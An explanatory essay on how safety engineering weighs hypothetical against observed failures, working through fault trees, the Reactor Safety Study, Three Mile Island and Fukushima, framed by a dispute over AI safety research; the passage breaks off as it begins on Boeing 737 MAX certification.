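# Hypothetical and observed failures in safety engineering, and what the comparison shows about AI safety

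## What counts as a hypothetical failure, and what equal attention would mean

Safety engineers study how a system could hurt people or destroy property, and change its design or use to prevent that. They learn from past failures and also analyze what could go wrong, usually before a plant or an aircraft enters service. One dispute about AI safety, the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, is over the balance between the two. Critics say that AI safety researchers speculate where engineers study accidents. Defenders reply that engineers study both past and possible failures, and point to nuclear power, aviation, chemicals and drugs.

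Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), specialists in the assurance of critical software, make one version of the complaint in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*. They object that the safety commitments from the 2024 Seoul conference focus narrowly on existential risks (human extinction, or a loss of comparable size and permanence) from "hypothesized future systems". They don't object to studying hypothetical failures in general, since they also rank the search for things that could go wrong among the most important and difficult steps in building any critical system.

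### Hazards, failure modes and precursors

A hazard is a condition of a system that can lead to harm, whether or not it has yet done so. The US military standard MIL-STD-882E begins its definition with "a real or potential condition", so the definition covers harm that nobody has yet seen. SEBoK's *System Safety*, part of a reference work for systems engineers, reproduces this definition.

A failure mode is a specific way in which a part or system can stop doing what it should. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) uses the example of a doorbell, which may stay silent when a visitor presses the button, ring when nobody has pressed it, or keep ringing after the visitor lets go. Two failure modes of the same part can have very different effects. In another of the handbook's examples, two amplifiers work side by side, each with a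 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. If one fails "open", the other keeps the system running, but if either fails "short", the whole system fails. In past use, 90% of failures in this type of amplifier were open, so counting only the short failures lowers the estimated chance of system failure from a single fault from 2 in 1,000 to 2 in 10,000.

A precursor, or near miss, is an observed event that did little or no harm but had "some, but not all, of the ingredients" of a serious accident (National Academy of Engineering, *Understanding Accident Precursors*). How severe an event must be to count is a matter of choice. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) includes every condition, event and sequence that leads up to an accident, while the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission reserves the term for events above a set severity. A high threshold misses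 events that nobody anticipated, and a low one overwhelms staff with false alarms. The 2004 report warns that a precise definition may be impossible for new technologies.

Shell had warnings it did not use before the 2014 explosion at its chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) describes how staff were warming up the reactors with ethylbenzene after a maintenance stop. Designers and operators believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Scientists had once shown this in tests, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated them. The new catalyst had already caused similar incidents at other Shell installations, where special conditions happened to prevent an explosion. The analysts at Moerdijk therefore considered impossible a reaction that had already been observed elsewhere in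 the company, which shows that whether a failure counts as hypothetical depends on which records the analysts have read.

Hazard analysis is a structured search, usually made before operation, for the ways a system could cause harm. Leveson, an engineer at MIT, describes it in a chapter on aviation psychology as "investigating an accident before it happens". Bloomfield and Rushby list it as the third of eight steps in engineering a system such as an autopilot, before anyone specifies how the system will work. According to a presentation from the NDIA, an American defence-industry association, the military standard also requires analysts to consider mishap data and lessons from older and similar systems when they identify hazards. The same legal or contractual duty therefore covers both hypothetical and observed failures, which makes the critics' contrast between them less sharp than it sounds.

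### Three grades of hypothetical failure

A hypothetical failure is one that has not happened in real use. The amount of evidence for such failures varies widely. An invented office building with two pumps that clear groundwater from its basement is enough to illustrate the differences.

Suppose both pumps in a system fail on the same night. Maintenance firms have seen single pumps fail, but nobody has seen these two fail together, so this is a new combination of known faults. Stamatelatos and colleagues think such combinations deserve more attention than they get. They argue that several frequent, nearly harmless events can add up to a disaster, and that such combinations are often worse for safety than a rare single catastrophe. Leveson would go further and include accidents in which nothing fails. At Moerdijk, an automatic device closed a line to keep liquid out of the flare, as its designers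 intended, but this also trapped gas, and the pressure burst the reactor.

Suppose the pump's manufacturer runs it on a bench with gritty water and the seal fails after 300 hours, though no customer has ever reported that kind of leak. This is a failure seen only in tests. The engineer knows that gritty water can make the seal fail, but not whether the water in any basement is that gritty. Arguments about such results are mostly about how closely the test matches conditions in real basements.

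Finally, suppose the drainpipe is made of a plastic that came on the market two years ago, and a chemist argues from its molecular structure that something in the groundwater will turn it brittle within thirty years. No pipe made of this plastic has cracked, and nobody has run a test that long, so only theory supports the prediction. The building's owner can check the chemistry and ask how related plastics have aged, but has no failure rate to use.

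The grade measures how strong the evidence is at a given date, not how bad the failure would be, and it can change as new evidence arrives. If the pipe cracked in an accelerated ageing test, the chemist's argument would be backed by a test result. If even one pipe cracked in a real cellar, the failure would count as observed.

### A fault tree with two pumps

Engineers' standard tool for analyzing new combinations of known faults is the fault tree, a diagram that breaks an unwanted event into the combinations of smaller failures that would produce it. The analyst starts from the unwanted event, called the "top event", and identifies its immediate causes, then the immediate causes of those, in steps as small as possible. Stamatelatos and colleagues advise stopping at the level of detail where the best failure data exist, usually whole components such as valves and pumps. If several failures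 must coincide, the analyst joins them with an AND gate and multiplies their probabilities, which is valid only if the failures are independent. If any one failure would be enough, the analyst uses an OR gate and, when the probabilities are small, adds them.

In the invented basement a controller starts both pumps about 50 times a year, and either pump alone keeps the floor dry. Each pump, for reasons of its own, fails once in 100 demands. The top event is that neither pump runs:

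$$P = \frac{1}{100} \times \frac{1}{100} = \frac{1}{10{,}000}$$

At 50 demands a year, that means one flood in 200 years. Over twenty years, the caretaker will record about 20 single-pump failures, and the basement will have a 90% chance of never flooding. In that case, the logbook will contain many of the inputs but no top event. An engineer who studied only observed floods would have nothing to study, and would be wrong to conclude from this that the building is safe.

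But both pumps draw on the same power supply. It is dead for about nine hours a year, so a demand that comes at a random moment finds no power once in 1,000 times. (A power cut on a dry day is a precursor in the exact sense: it does no damage, and it supplies the number.) Loss of power stops both pumps by itself, so it enters the tree through an OR gate:

$$P = 0.001 + 0.999 \times 0.0001 \approx 0.0011$$

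The answer is now eleven times as high. An analyst who forgot the power supply would have got every number right and the result badly wrong. It gets worse if the owner asks whether to buy a third pump:

| Arrangement | Chance that no pump runs, per demand | Average time between floods |
|---|---|---|
| Two pumps, power supply left out of the tree | 1 in 10,000 | 200 years |
| Two pumps, power supply included | 1 in 909 | 18 years |
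| Three pumps, power supply left out of the tree | 1 in 1,000,000 | 20,000 years |
| Three pumps, power supply included | 1 in 999 | 20 years |

In the flawed fault tree, the third pump makes floods a hundred times rarer. In the real basement, it makes them only about 9% rarer, and the money should have been spent on a second power source. Even the corrected figures probably understate the risk of flooding, because storms cause high water and power cuts at the same time.

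A shared power supply is an easy case, because any competent analyst includes it in the fault tree. Stamatelatos and colleagues and the International Atomic Energy Agency reserve the term "common cause failure" for shared causes that the tree does not show explicitly, such as a flaw in one batch of material, vibration or damp that reaches every unit, or a fitter who installs all the check valves backwards. The handbook's example has three redundant components, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail together is 1 in a billion. If 1% of failures come from a cause that the components share, the chance is 1 in 100,000, ten thousand times as high.

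That 1% comes from records of past failures. Precursors can also be used to check the whole calculation. The National Academy of Engineering committee points out that risk models may wrongly treat two events as independent. If the events in fact tend to occur together, near misses that involve both will turn up more often than the model predicts. With three independent pumps in the basement, the caretaker should see exactly two of them fail on the same demand about once in 67 years. If it happens twice in one winter, the tree is almost certainly wrong, and the owner learns this without a flood because the third pump worked both times.

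Some failures never appear in a fault tree. Analysts model the operator who forgets a step, but Stamatelatos and colleagues say they generally leave out the operator who does something actively wrong, because nobody can list all the wrong actions or assign probabilities to them. At Moerdijk, for example, the operators thought the reactor was starting too slowly and turned up the heat when it was already too high.

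### What "comparable attention" could mean

The defenders' claim is partly about amount, since engineers are supposed to give comparable attention to hypothetical and observed failures. Attention could mean money, staff time, legal duties, the number of scenarios studied or weight in decisions. These measures sometimes give clearly different results.

Money and staff time are hard to divide between hypothetical and observed failures because the same work often addresses both. The fault tree above concerns a flood that has never happened but is built entirely from observed failure rates, so it is unclear which budget it belongs to. *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops* describes a hospital pilot in which every incident report led to two reviews, one of what had happened and one of whether the department's list of possible failures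 needed a new entry. Two safety officers supervised the first review and one ran the second. This gives a rough split of staff in one department, but not of the hours they spent.

Legal duties are easier to count, and they matter. Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022), in *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, interviewed eight people who work on complex systems and heard that formal hazard analysis is used mainly in regulated industries, and that some organisations avoid looking for hazards so that they won't be culpable later. One consultant complained of firms that do the analysis mostly to placate newer staff. Eight interviews are weak evidence of how common these practices are, but they are enough to show that a firm can carry out an analysis and give it no weight.

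The number of scenarios can also mislead because a long list can still omit an important one. Leveson recounts a comparison at a fertilizer plant where, before opening, an experienced team had carried out a HAZOP (a hazard and operability study, which looks for ways a process could deviate from normal running) and produced 436 actions. A hydrogen fire later broke out, and the list did not include one of its contributors, the need to cut off a seal gas valve when another unit tripped. Leveson uses the case to support STPA, a rival method built on her own theory of accidents, so her verdict on HAZOP deserves some caution, but the point about long lists still holds.

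Weight in decisions is the measure closest to what the two sides are arguing about, but it is the hardest to observe. Early in the Apollo programme, somebody at NASA asked how likely a crew was to reach the moon and return safely, and the calculated probability was unacceptably low. According to the foreword of the NASA handbook, this result discouraged the agency from using quantitative risk analysis until after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, and it relied on qualitative methods until then. Measured by staff time, the Apollo calculation was attention to a hypothetical failure, but its effect on decisions was to make NASA less willing to do further analysis of that kind.

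A brief search of the literature found no study that measures how any industry divides its effort between hypothetical and observed failures. Researchers have measured the overlap between the two, mostly in hospitals, by counting how many reported incidents a team had predicted. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* covers two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. Of 22 incidents that staff reported over three years, 13 (59%) were of types the teams had predicted, and seven of the other nine were doses that patients never received. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* covers lung radiotherapy at a British centre, where the prior analysis missed 13 of 38 incidents.

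These numbers measure how good the predictions were, so they can't be used to set a budget. One result from the antibiotic study does bear on the dispute, though. Staff had recorded the incidents as causing no harm or minor harm, while the teams had scored the severity of the matching failures as high as major injury. The teams may have overestimated the severity, or the hospital may have been lucky for three years. Thirteen incidents are too few to tell which, and the same doubt applies to any failure that is predicted to be severe but has only mild incidents on record so far.

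Without a measured split, the comparison has to rest on case histories. The same three questions apply to reactors, airliners, chemical plants, medicines, pig-organ transplants and AI. What had people studied before any accident, and on which grade of evidence? What did the record of faults, near misses and accidents then show? Which of the two changed a decision, meaning that a design, a rule or a licence would have been different without it? An analysis or accident report that nobody acted on counts towards the first or second question respectively, but not the third.

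## Nuclear power: the Reactor Safety Study and Three Mile Island

The engineers who built the first nuclear reactors had no accident record to learn from. In 1947 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, asked a committee of outside experts to judge the safety of proposed reactors. One early question was whether a government laboratory could build a test reactor in Chicago or had to build it in an empty part of Idaho.

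The committee's first answer was distance. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400*, a history for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975, gives the formula that the physicist Edward Teller and his fellow members proposed for the radius of empty land around a reactor:

$$R\ (\text{miles}) = 0.01\sqrt{P\ (\text{kilowatts})}$$

A reactor of 250 megawatts would need 5 miles on every side, and one ten times as powerful would need 16. The committee's members admitted that they chose such large distances because they knew so little. The rule failed almost immediately at Hanford, the federal plutonium site in Washington State, because the required distances extended past the edge of the reservation and the government wanted the plutonium. The Hanford reactors had also developed safety problems that their emergency shutdown systems did not allow for, so the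 committee had to consider observed faults as well as hypothetical ones.

### Designing for accidents that had not happened

Regulators came to rely mainly on the design-basis accident, a postulated accident that a plant must be able to withstand. Designers listed the faults they considered credible, such as a loss of outside power or a break in a main cooling pipe, and the AEC required equipment to deal with each. They left out a meteor strike, which was possible but not considered credible. Engineers decided what was credible by judgement rather than calculation. The AEC therefore based its requirements for pumps, valves and backup supplies on accidents that no power reactor had suffered.

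Attempts to calculate the odds of a reactor disaster failed for twenty years. In 1953 the head of statistics for General Electric at Hanford proposed treating a disaster as a chain of small malfunctions and mistakes, estimating the probability of each, and combining the results. Within eight months the company concluded that it could not get realistic figures. Its staff struggled to imagine all the ways a reactor could fail, and the failure records did not suit the statistical method. Neither the statisticians nor the engineers understood both the reactors and the statistics.

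In 1957 the AEC issued WASH-740, a Brookhaven National Laboratory report on the worst accident a large nuclear plant could have. The consequences looked alarming, but the report gave no usable probabilities. Some of the experts consulted refused to guess how likely such an accident was, because a guess would lend credit to the idea that anyone could know. A member of Congress later pressed for an update, expecting newer safety systems to reduce the estimated consequences, but the results were worse because the new reactors were larger.

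The AEC then hired a contractor to show that a major accident was very improbable. The contractor estimated the probability at between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion per year. At the lower figure, a reactor would run on average for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before a major accident. AEC staff did not believe the estimates. They traced the error to the omission of common-cause failures, the same omission that made a third basement pump seem worth buying in the earlier example. The agency never published the update.

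The large pipe break became the most important design-basis accident, and by 1972 critics were asking in public hearings whether the emergency cooling system would work if one happened. The government responded by simulating the accident at the Loss-of-Fluid Test, a small reactor in Idaho where engineers could reproduce a large break in the cooling loop of a working nuclear core and measure how hot the fuel got. They ran the first such test with nuclear heat in December 1978, and the fuel stayed cooler than the cautious licensing calculations had assumed. Engineers had now observed the effects of a large break in a test, though a small reactor can't settle every question about a big one. Less than four months later, a commercial reactor at Three Mile Island lost its cooling water through a much smaller hole, and the engineers in Idaho turned to small breaks.

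### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1970 Mike Gravel, a senator from Alaska and a critic of nuclear power, asked to see the unpublished update of WASH-740. The AEC refused but promised a new study that would include probabilities. Stephen Hanauer, an AEC adviser, recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT, to lead it. "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Hanauer wondered, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*.

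More than 50 people worked on the Reactor Safety Study for three years. It cost $3 million, according to *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short NRC account by the agency's historian, Thomas Wellock. The final report, WASH-1400, came out in October 1975. It was the first full probabilistic risk assessment of nuclear plants, a calculation of how likely each accident sequence is and how much harm it would do.

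Rasmussen's team studied two plants in detail, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. For each plant, they listed the faults that could start an accident, traced how the safety systems could then work or fail, and used fault trees to calculate the probability of each failure. For the sequences that damaged the core, they estimated how much radioactive material would escape from the containment building, how it would spread, and what doses people would receive. The team tried to use realistic assumptions, rather than the deliberately pessimistic ones used in licensing calculations, because it wanted to find out which accidents mattered most.

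The figure usually quoted from the study is about one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). This rate was higher than experts had expected, but the team also calculated that most core melts would do less harm than many people had thought.

The ranking of accidents proved more useful than the total. Large pipe breaks, the focus of licensing, mattered less than people had believed, and small leaks mattered more. According to draft chapters of the NRC's inquiry into Three Mile Island (forwarded in Denton, 1980), a very small leak was 50 times as likely as a large one to start an accident in the study's most serious class. Plants have many more small pipes than large ones, and builders install the large ones under stricter codes. The study team also singled out the loss of all alternating-current power, on which most of a plant's safety pumps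 depend.

In March 1975, between the draft and final versions of the Reactor Safety Study, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama burned for seven hours and affected more than 1,600 cables, 628 of them important to safety. Rasmussen's team then added an estimate of how likely such a fire was to damage a reactor core. Bartel describes this estimate as the first fire risk assessment of its kind.

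Critics attacked the report as propaganda, and the charge had some merit for the summary. The AEC's chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, had told Congress that a major accident was about as likely as drawing four of a kind in poker, twice. The comparison implied a precision that the accident estimates lacked, since poker odds can be calculated exactly. In 1977, after a complaint from Congress, the NRC appointed seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the work. In their September 1978 report, they praised the method and strongly endorsed its use in regulation, but objected to the treatment of earthquakes, fires and human error, to optimistic assumptions about evacuation, and above all to how confidently the results were stated.

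Lewis said on *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of the television programme The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, that his panel had no reason to think Rasmussen's team had overstated or understated the risk, but was sure it had greatly understated the uncertainty. Engineers at Science Applications, a consultancy, argued in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* that the accident figures were most likely too high by a factor of 12 and could not be too low by more than a factor of 4. But they too thought the error bars were too narrow, by a factor of 13.

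In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary. WISE International, which campaigns against nuclear power, quotes the agency's statement that it no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable. A senior official later told the NRC's historian that the decision "had a chilling effect on the staff." Saul Levine, who had directed the study with Rasmussen, had already used it to find rules that were too strict and others that were too lax. But the study had changed very little by then, and the agency still gave most of its attention in licensing and research to large breaks.

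### The same accident twice

Pressurized water reactors, the type at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, keep their cooling water at nearly 150 times atmospheric pressure so that it stays liquid at high temperatures. A tank called the pressurizer, part water and part steam, controls the pressure. A relief valve on top opens if the pressure gets too high, and operators can shut a second valve, the block valve, if the first one sticks open. The operators at Three Mile Island had no gauge for the water level around the core, so they judged it by the level in the pressurizer.

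The water level in the pressurizer normally indicates whether the reactor has enough water, but it becomes misleading if the relief valve sticks open. Steam then escapes, the pressure falls, and the water around the core starts to boil. The steam bubbles take up room and push water into the pressurizer, so the level there rises while the reactor is losing water. An operator who trusts the level gauge will think there is too much water and turn off the emergency pumps.

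Westinghouse engineers had worked this out for their own reactors in 1971, according to the inquiry chapters that Denton sent out. It happened in August 1974 at a Westinghouse reactor in Beznau, Switzerland, where the relief valve stuck and the pressurizer level went off the top of the scale. The operators shut the block valve within two or three minutes, and Westinghouse concluded that the protection systems had worked as designed. The company did not report the event to American regulators at the time because it did not think it had to.

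On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, whose reactor came from Babcock & Wilcox, the company that also supplied Three Mile Island. A false signal had stopped the flow of water to one of the two steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. The reactor's water heated up and the relief valve opened. Because a relay was missing from its control circuit, the valve opened and closed rapidly before sticking open. The emergency pumps started automatically after about three minutes. Three minutes later, the operators saw the water level rising and switched them off. The falling pressure puzzled them, but the alarm printer was too far behind to help, and one indicator wrongly showed the valve as shut. After about 22 minutes, an alarm for high pressure in the containment building alerted one operator that water was leaking from the reactor, and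 he closed the block valve.

The accident at Three Mile Island began 36 seconds after four in the morning on 28 March 1979, when the pumps feeding the steam generators stopped. The relief valve opened, and eight seconds after the first pump stopped, the reactor shut itself down. The valve should have closed five seconds later but stayed open. A light on the panel showed only that the signal to close had been sent, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was shut. This account comes from the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), usually called the Kemeny Commission.

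Two other valves, which should have let backup water into the steam generators, were closed by mistake, and a maintenance tag covered one of the two lights that would have shown this. An operator opened them after eight minutes. More than 100 alarms were going off, and the commission concluded that the closed valves added to the confusion but did not affect the outcome.

The emergency pumps started two minutes into the accident, and an operator cut them back about two and a half minutes later. He had been trained to avoid filling the system completely, because that makes the pressure hard to control. More than a third of the cooling water escaped in the first 100 minutes. The main pumps began to shake because they were pumping steam along with water, so the operators turned them off.

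| | Davis-Besse, 1977 | Three Mile Island, 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor power at the start | 9% | 97% |
| First fault | False signal stopped water to one steam generator | Pumps feeding both steam generators stopped |
| Relief valve | Stuck open | Stuck open |
| Operators cut back the emergency pumps | After about 6 minutes | After about 4½ minutes |
| Water in the reactor began to boil | After about 7½ minutes | After about 5½ minutes |
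| Operators shut the block valve | After about 22 minutes | After 2 hours 22 minutes |
| Damage to the core | Not severe | Cladding failed on about 90% of the fuel rods |

The NRC's investigators called the Davis-Besse incident "almost an exact copy" of the later accident. They thought it ended well because the reactor was new and running at low power, so its fuel gave off little heat after shutdown, and because the operators found the open valve in time. At Three Mile Island, part of the core melted, but the containment building held nearly all the radioactive material. The commissioners expected too few extra cancers to ever be detected, and possibly none. They estimated the accident's cost at between $1 billion and $2 billion.

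### Why the warning did not reach the operators

At least five groups looked into Davis-Besse, and several people noticed the important point. According to the inquiry chapters that Denton sent out, one NRC engineer plotted the data and saw that steam had raised the water level, but he didn't think it significant and considered the operators' behaviour another office's business. A colleague drafted a note asking why the operators had turned off the pumps, but the regional inspectors running the investigation had no record or memory of receiving it.

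Other reviewers decided that the Davis-Besse event couldn't happen elsewhere, because the signal that started it came from a control system unique to that plant, a different manufacturer had made the relief valves at other Babcock & Wilcox plants, and the missing relay was a local oversight. All of this was true, but other plants had relief valves that could stick in the same way, and their operators watched the same kind of gauge. The commission later counted nine earlier occasions on which relief valves had stuck open at Babcock & Wilcox plants. Whether the failure at Three Mile Island counts as new therefore depends on how narrowly one describes it. The missing relay did not recur, but a valve had stuck and a gauge had misled operators before, and the reviewers had the evidence.

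The supplier's engineers came closest to preventing the accident. Joseph Kelly, whom Babcock & Wilcox had sent to Davis-Besse, wrote a memo in November 1977 asking for clearer instructions on when operators may stop the emergency pumps. His colleague Bert Dunn urged the same thing in February 1978. A company memo quoted by the Kemeny Commission warned that if the incident at Davis-Besse had happened at full power, it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been uncovered. The company sent out no new instructions, although Kelly and Dunn came to believe that it had.

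Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned utility, came to the same concern through analysis. His report went to Babcock & Wilcox in April 1978, and the company took nine months to answer. It regarded the technical issues as settled and spent most of its effort explaining why. Reviewers at the NRC were asked in a January 1978 memo to make sure that operators of future plants had proper guidance, but the memo did not cover plants already running. One NRC inspector spent about five months trying to get his concerns about Davis-Besse taken seriously, then bypassed his superiors and went to two of the agency's commissioners, who listened to him a week before the accident.

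The staff at Three Mile Island might have missed this information even if it had reached them. The training department there held one two-hour class a year on experience at other plants. The NRC filed its published description of the Davis-Besse event under "valve malfunction" and left out that the operators had stopped the pumps. The supplier's training simulator could not show a rising water level together with falling pressure, so operators had never practised with this critical pattern.

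Three Mile Island had its own warning a year before the accident, when its relief valve stuck open. The company responded to this observed failure by installing an indicator light, but the light did not show the valve's actual position, and it misled the operators in 1979.

### A "preoccupation" with large breaks

The Kemeny Commission blamed the way the industry had chosen its hypothetical accidents. Regulators and designers had looked for the worst possible equipment failure, settled on the break of a huge pipe, and studied it carefully. The commission wrote that a "preoccupation developed with such large-break accidents", along with a mistaken belief that smaller ones would take care of themselves. A large break empties the reactor so fast that only automatic systems can respond, so a plant designed around it relies little on its operators. But a small leak can go on for hours, and the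 outcome may depend on whether the operators understand it.

The commissioners gave examples of this effect. In 1975 the NRC considered requiring more instruments for diagnosing accidents, but industry opponents delayed the plan, arguing in part that the instruments would cover accidents beyond the design basis. During licensing, the owner of Three Mile Island had argued that hydrogen would not build up significantly for weeks after a large break, and the NRC had agreed. In the accident, hot fuel cladding reacted with steam and within ten hours produced enough hydrogen to burn or explode inside the containment building.

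Thomas Pigford, a professor of nuclear engineering at Berkeley and a member of the commission, agreed with most of its report but thought this criticism went too far. In his *Supplemental View*, he wrote that the possibility of such an accident "was known and had been analyzed and predicted". He also disputed the hydrogen example, arguing that an analysis of any break, large or small, would predict a great deal of hydrogen if it assumed that operators reduced the cooling water as much as they did at Three Mile Island.

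Pigford also objected to the commission's finding that applicants for a licence had to analyse only single failures. He explained that the so-called single-failure rule requires the designer to assume at least three failures: some component fails, the plant loses either its outside or its internal power supply, and the further component whose failure would make matters worst also fails. But all three are equipment failures, and Pigford's diagnosis of the problems with operators is close to the commission's. He thought the safety analyses had ignored poor training and bad procedures, and what these could lead to if the relief valve stuck.

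Both sides can be right about small breaks, because engineers had predicted them, in the Reactor Safety Study and elsewhere, but regulators, suppliers and plant owners had done little with the prediction. The commission complained that the NRC had made no systematic use of the study. The industry had given a great deal of attention to one hypothetical accident in which operators played no part, so the problem at Three Mile Island was not a lack of attention to hypothetical failures.

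The Reactor Safety Study identified small leaks and operator error as important, but as Bartel notes, its analysis of Surry contains no sequence in which operators misread a gauge and turn off pumps they need. Analysts generally leave such actively wrong actions out of fault trees, as the NASA handbook acknowledges. Robert Budnitz, a member of the Lewis panel, said forty years later that the study had missed no important accident sequence. That seems fair at the level of broad categories, but the operators at Three Mile Island needed something more specific.

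It took the accident at Three Mile Island to make the NRC use its own risk assessment of hypothetical accidents. Official inquiries called for more risk assessment, and by 1982 the NRC's chairman was describing it as important to licensing, regulation and the choice of research. New work on human error, which the Lewis review had asked for, also began.

### Was one melted core in 480 reactor-years a surprise?

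If the study's headline figure was right, how likely was it that the United States would have had at least one core melt by 1979? Pigford, in a note to the Kemeny Commission's report, puts American experience at 480 reactor-years. The chance of at least one melt in that time is one minus the chance of none:

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{20{,}000}\right)^{480} \approx 0.024$$

That is 2.4%, or about 1 in 42, which would be unlucky but not absurd. The answer depends heavily on the rate, which Lewis and his colleagues said nobody knew well. The table applies Science Applications' proposed limits to the headline figure.

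| Assumed rate of core melts | Chance of at least one in 480 reactor-years |
|---|---|
| 1 in 240,000 (study too pessimistic by a factor of 12) | 0.2% |
| 1 in 20,000 (headline figure) | 2.4% |
| 1 in 5,000 (study too optimistic by a factor of 4) | 9.2% |
| 1 in 400 | 70% |

The last row is included because of a puzzling claim in the Kemeny Commission's findings that, on the study's own figures, an accident like Three Mile Island "should have been expected" within the 400 or more reactor-years that had passed. That would require a rate of around 1 in 400 reactor-years, fifty times the headline figure for core melts. The most likely explanation is that the commissioners were counting small leaks of this size, which are far more common than core melts. A leak melts the core only if the emergency cooling also fails, and at Three Mile Island it failed because the operators turned it down.

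One accident is weak but useful evidence about a rate. If the true rate had been 1 in 2,000, the chance of at least one core melt would have been 21%, nine times as high as under the headline figure. Anyone who had thought the two rates equally plausible before the accident should have clearly favoured the higher one afterwards. This calculation should be treated with some caution, because nobody would be doing it if the core had survived.

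By the end of 2011, core melts had also been more frequent worldwide than the Reactor Safety Study's estimate of 1 in 20,000 reactor-years. The world's power reactors had run for roughly 14,500 reactor-years, so the estimate implies 0.7 core melts. There had been three major accidents, at Three Mile Island, at Chernobyl in 1986 and at Fukushima in 2011. At the estimated rate, the chance of three or more was about 4%. The observed rate is about one accident per 4,800 reactor-years, or one melted core per 2,900, because three cores melted at Fukushima.

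That choice alone changes the observed rate by two thirds, and adding early reactors that suffered smaller partial melts raises it further, so the comparison is shaky. The calculation also treats reactors as independent, but a single tsunami disabled three at Fukushima. The Reactor Safety Study analysed two American plants running at full power, whereas Chernobyl was a Soviet reactor of a quite different design, undergoing a test at low power. The study also dealt poorly with earthquakes and left out much of the danger from the sea, so Fukushima is weak evidence about whether the study analysed pumps and valves correctly.

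Reactors have also changed, partly because of these accidents. The NRC's next large study, in 1990, used more than 15 years of new data and estimated lower risks than WASH-1400 for the plants it examined. Today's plants could therefore have a low accident rate even though the rate over the whole of history is higher. But we can't confirm the low figure from the operating record without many thousands more reactor-years of operation.

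### Putting near misses through the calculation

A quicker check uses accidents that nearly happened. Before 1979 the NRC collected fault reports from every plant but had no systematic way of searching them for danger signs. The Lewis panel had recommended using the tools of risk assessment to study precursors, and in 1979 the NRC set up the Accident Sequence Precursor programme to do so. Analysts take a real event, enter the failures that occurred into the plant's risk model, and calculate the probability of core damage given those failures. The event counts as a precursor if that probability is at least 1 in a million.

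The basement with two pumps shows how this works. Normally the chance that no pump runs is 1 in 909 each time the controller calls for one. Suppose the caretaker discovers that one pump has been broken for a month. The model now has a single pump and the shared power supply, and the chance for each demand in that month was

$$0.001 + 0.999 \times 0.01 \approx 0.011$$

or 1 in 91. Nothing got wet, but the building was ten times closer to a flood than its owner believed. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* gives a similar example, an emergency cooling pump that turns out to have been broken for some time.

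Without the model, an analyst would see the broken pump as only a maintenance problem. The method would also have improved the review of Davis-Besse, where the NRC's investigators found that nobody had seriously considered what would have happened if the reactor had been at higher power or the operators had taken longer to find the valve. The method can't replace imagination, because an analyst who has left a cause out of the model will underrate every near miss that involves it.

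In 1995 the NRC decided to use risk assessment in all its regulatory work as far as the methods and data allowed, but to complement its older design-basis rules, not replace them. New rules could still take years. In 1975 Rasmussen's team identified a complete loss of alternating-current power as an important danger, but the NRC did not issue a rule on it until 1988. The balance between the two approaches may now shift, because President Trump ordered the agency in May 2025 to overhaul its regulations and gave it 18 months to issue the final versions.

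TEPCO, the owner of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant on Japan's Pacific coast, had evidence that a large tsunami could hit the site but did not build higher defences in time. Geologists had found deposits from a great tsunami that struck the coast to the north in 869. In 2008 engineers working for TEPCO calculated that a wave could reach 15.7 metres at the site, but the company had prepared for only 5.7 metres. The calculation assumed a large earthquake on a stretch of the ocean trench where none was on record, and managers asked for further study instead of building a wall. On 11 March 2011 the reactors shut down after an earthquake and emergency power came on as planned. Then a wave of about 14 metres flooded the site and knocked out the power, and three reactor cores melted.

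## Aviation: certification of the Boeing 737 MAX and the record of near misses

Airliners make tens of millions of flights a year, so aviation regulators have the long operating record that reactor engineers lack. Even so, before a manufacturer can sell a new type of airliner in the United States, it must persuade the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that certain failures won't happen in the whole life of the fleet, including some that have never happened to any aircraft. Engineers had considered the failure that later caused two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, but they misjudged how bad it would be. Before the 2025 collision near Washington, the record already contained evidence of the danger, but the people who could have acted on it didn't.

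### Sorting failures by how bad they would be

Certification starts with a functional hazard assessment. Engineers list what the aircraft and each system must do, such as steering, braking or showing the airspeed, and ask what would happen if each function stopped or went wrong. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) recommends doing this early and updating it as the design develops. Engineers can draw on service experience with similar systems, but for a complex system they also have to examine possible failures individually and in combination.

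Each failure goes into a severity class, which determines how often it is allowed to happen. Rule 25.1309 sets the legal requirement, and the FAA gives the allowed frequencies in its guidance.

| Class | Typical effect | Highest allowed probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, or some discomfort | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly more work for the crew, or possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
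| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to be relied on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

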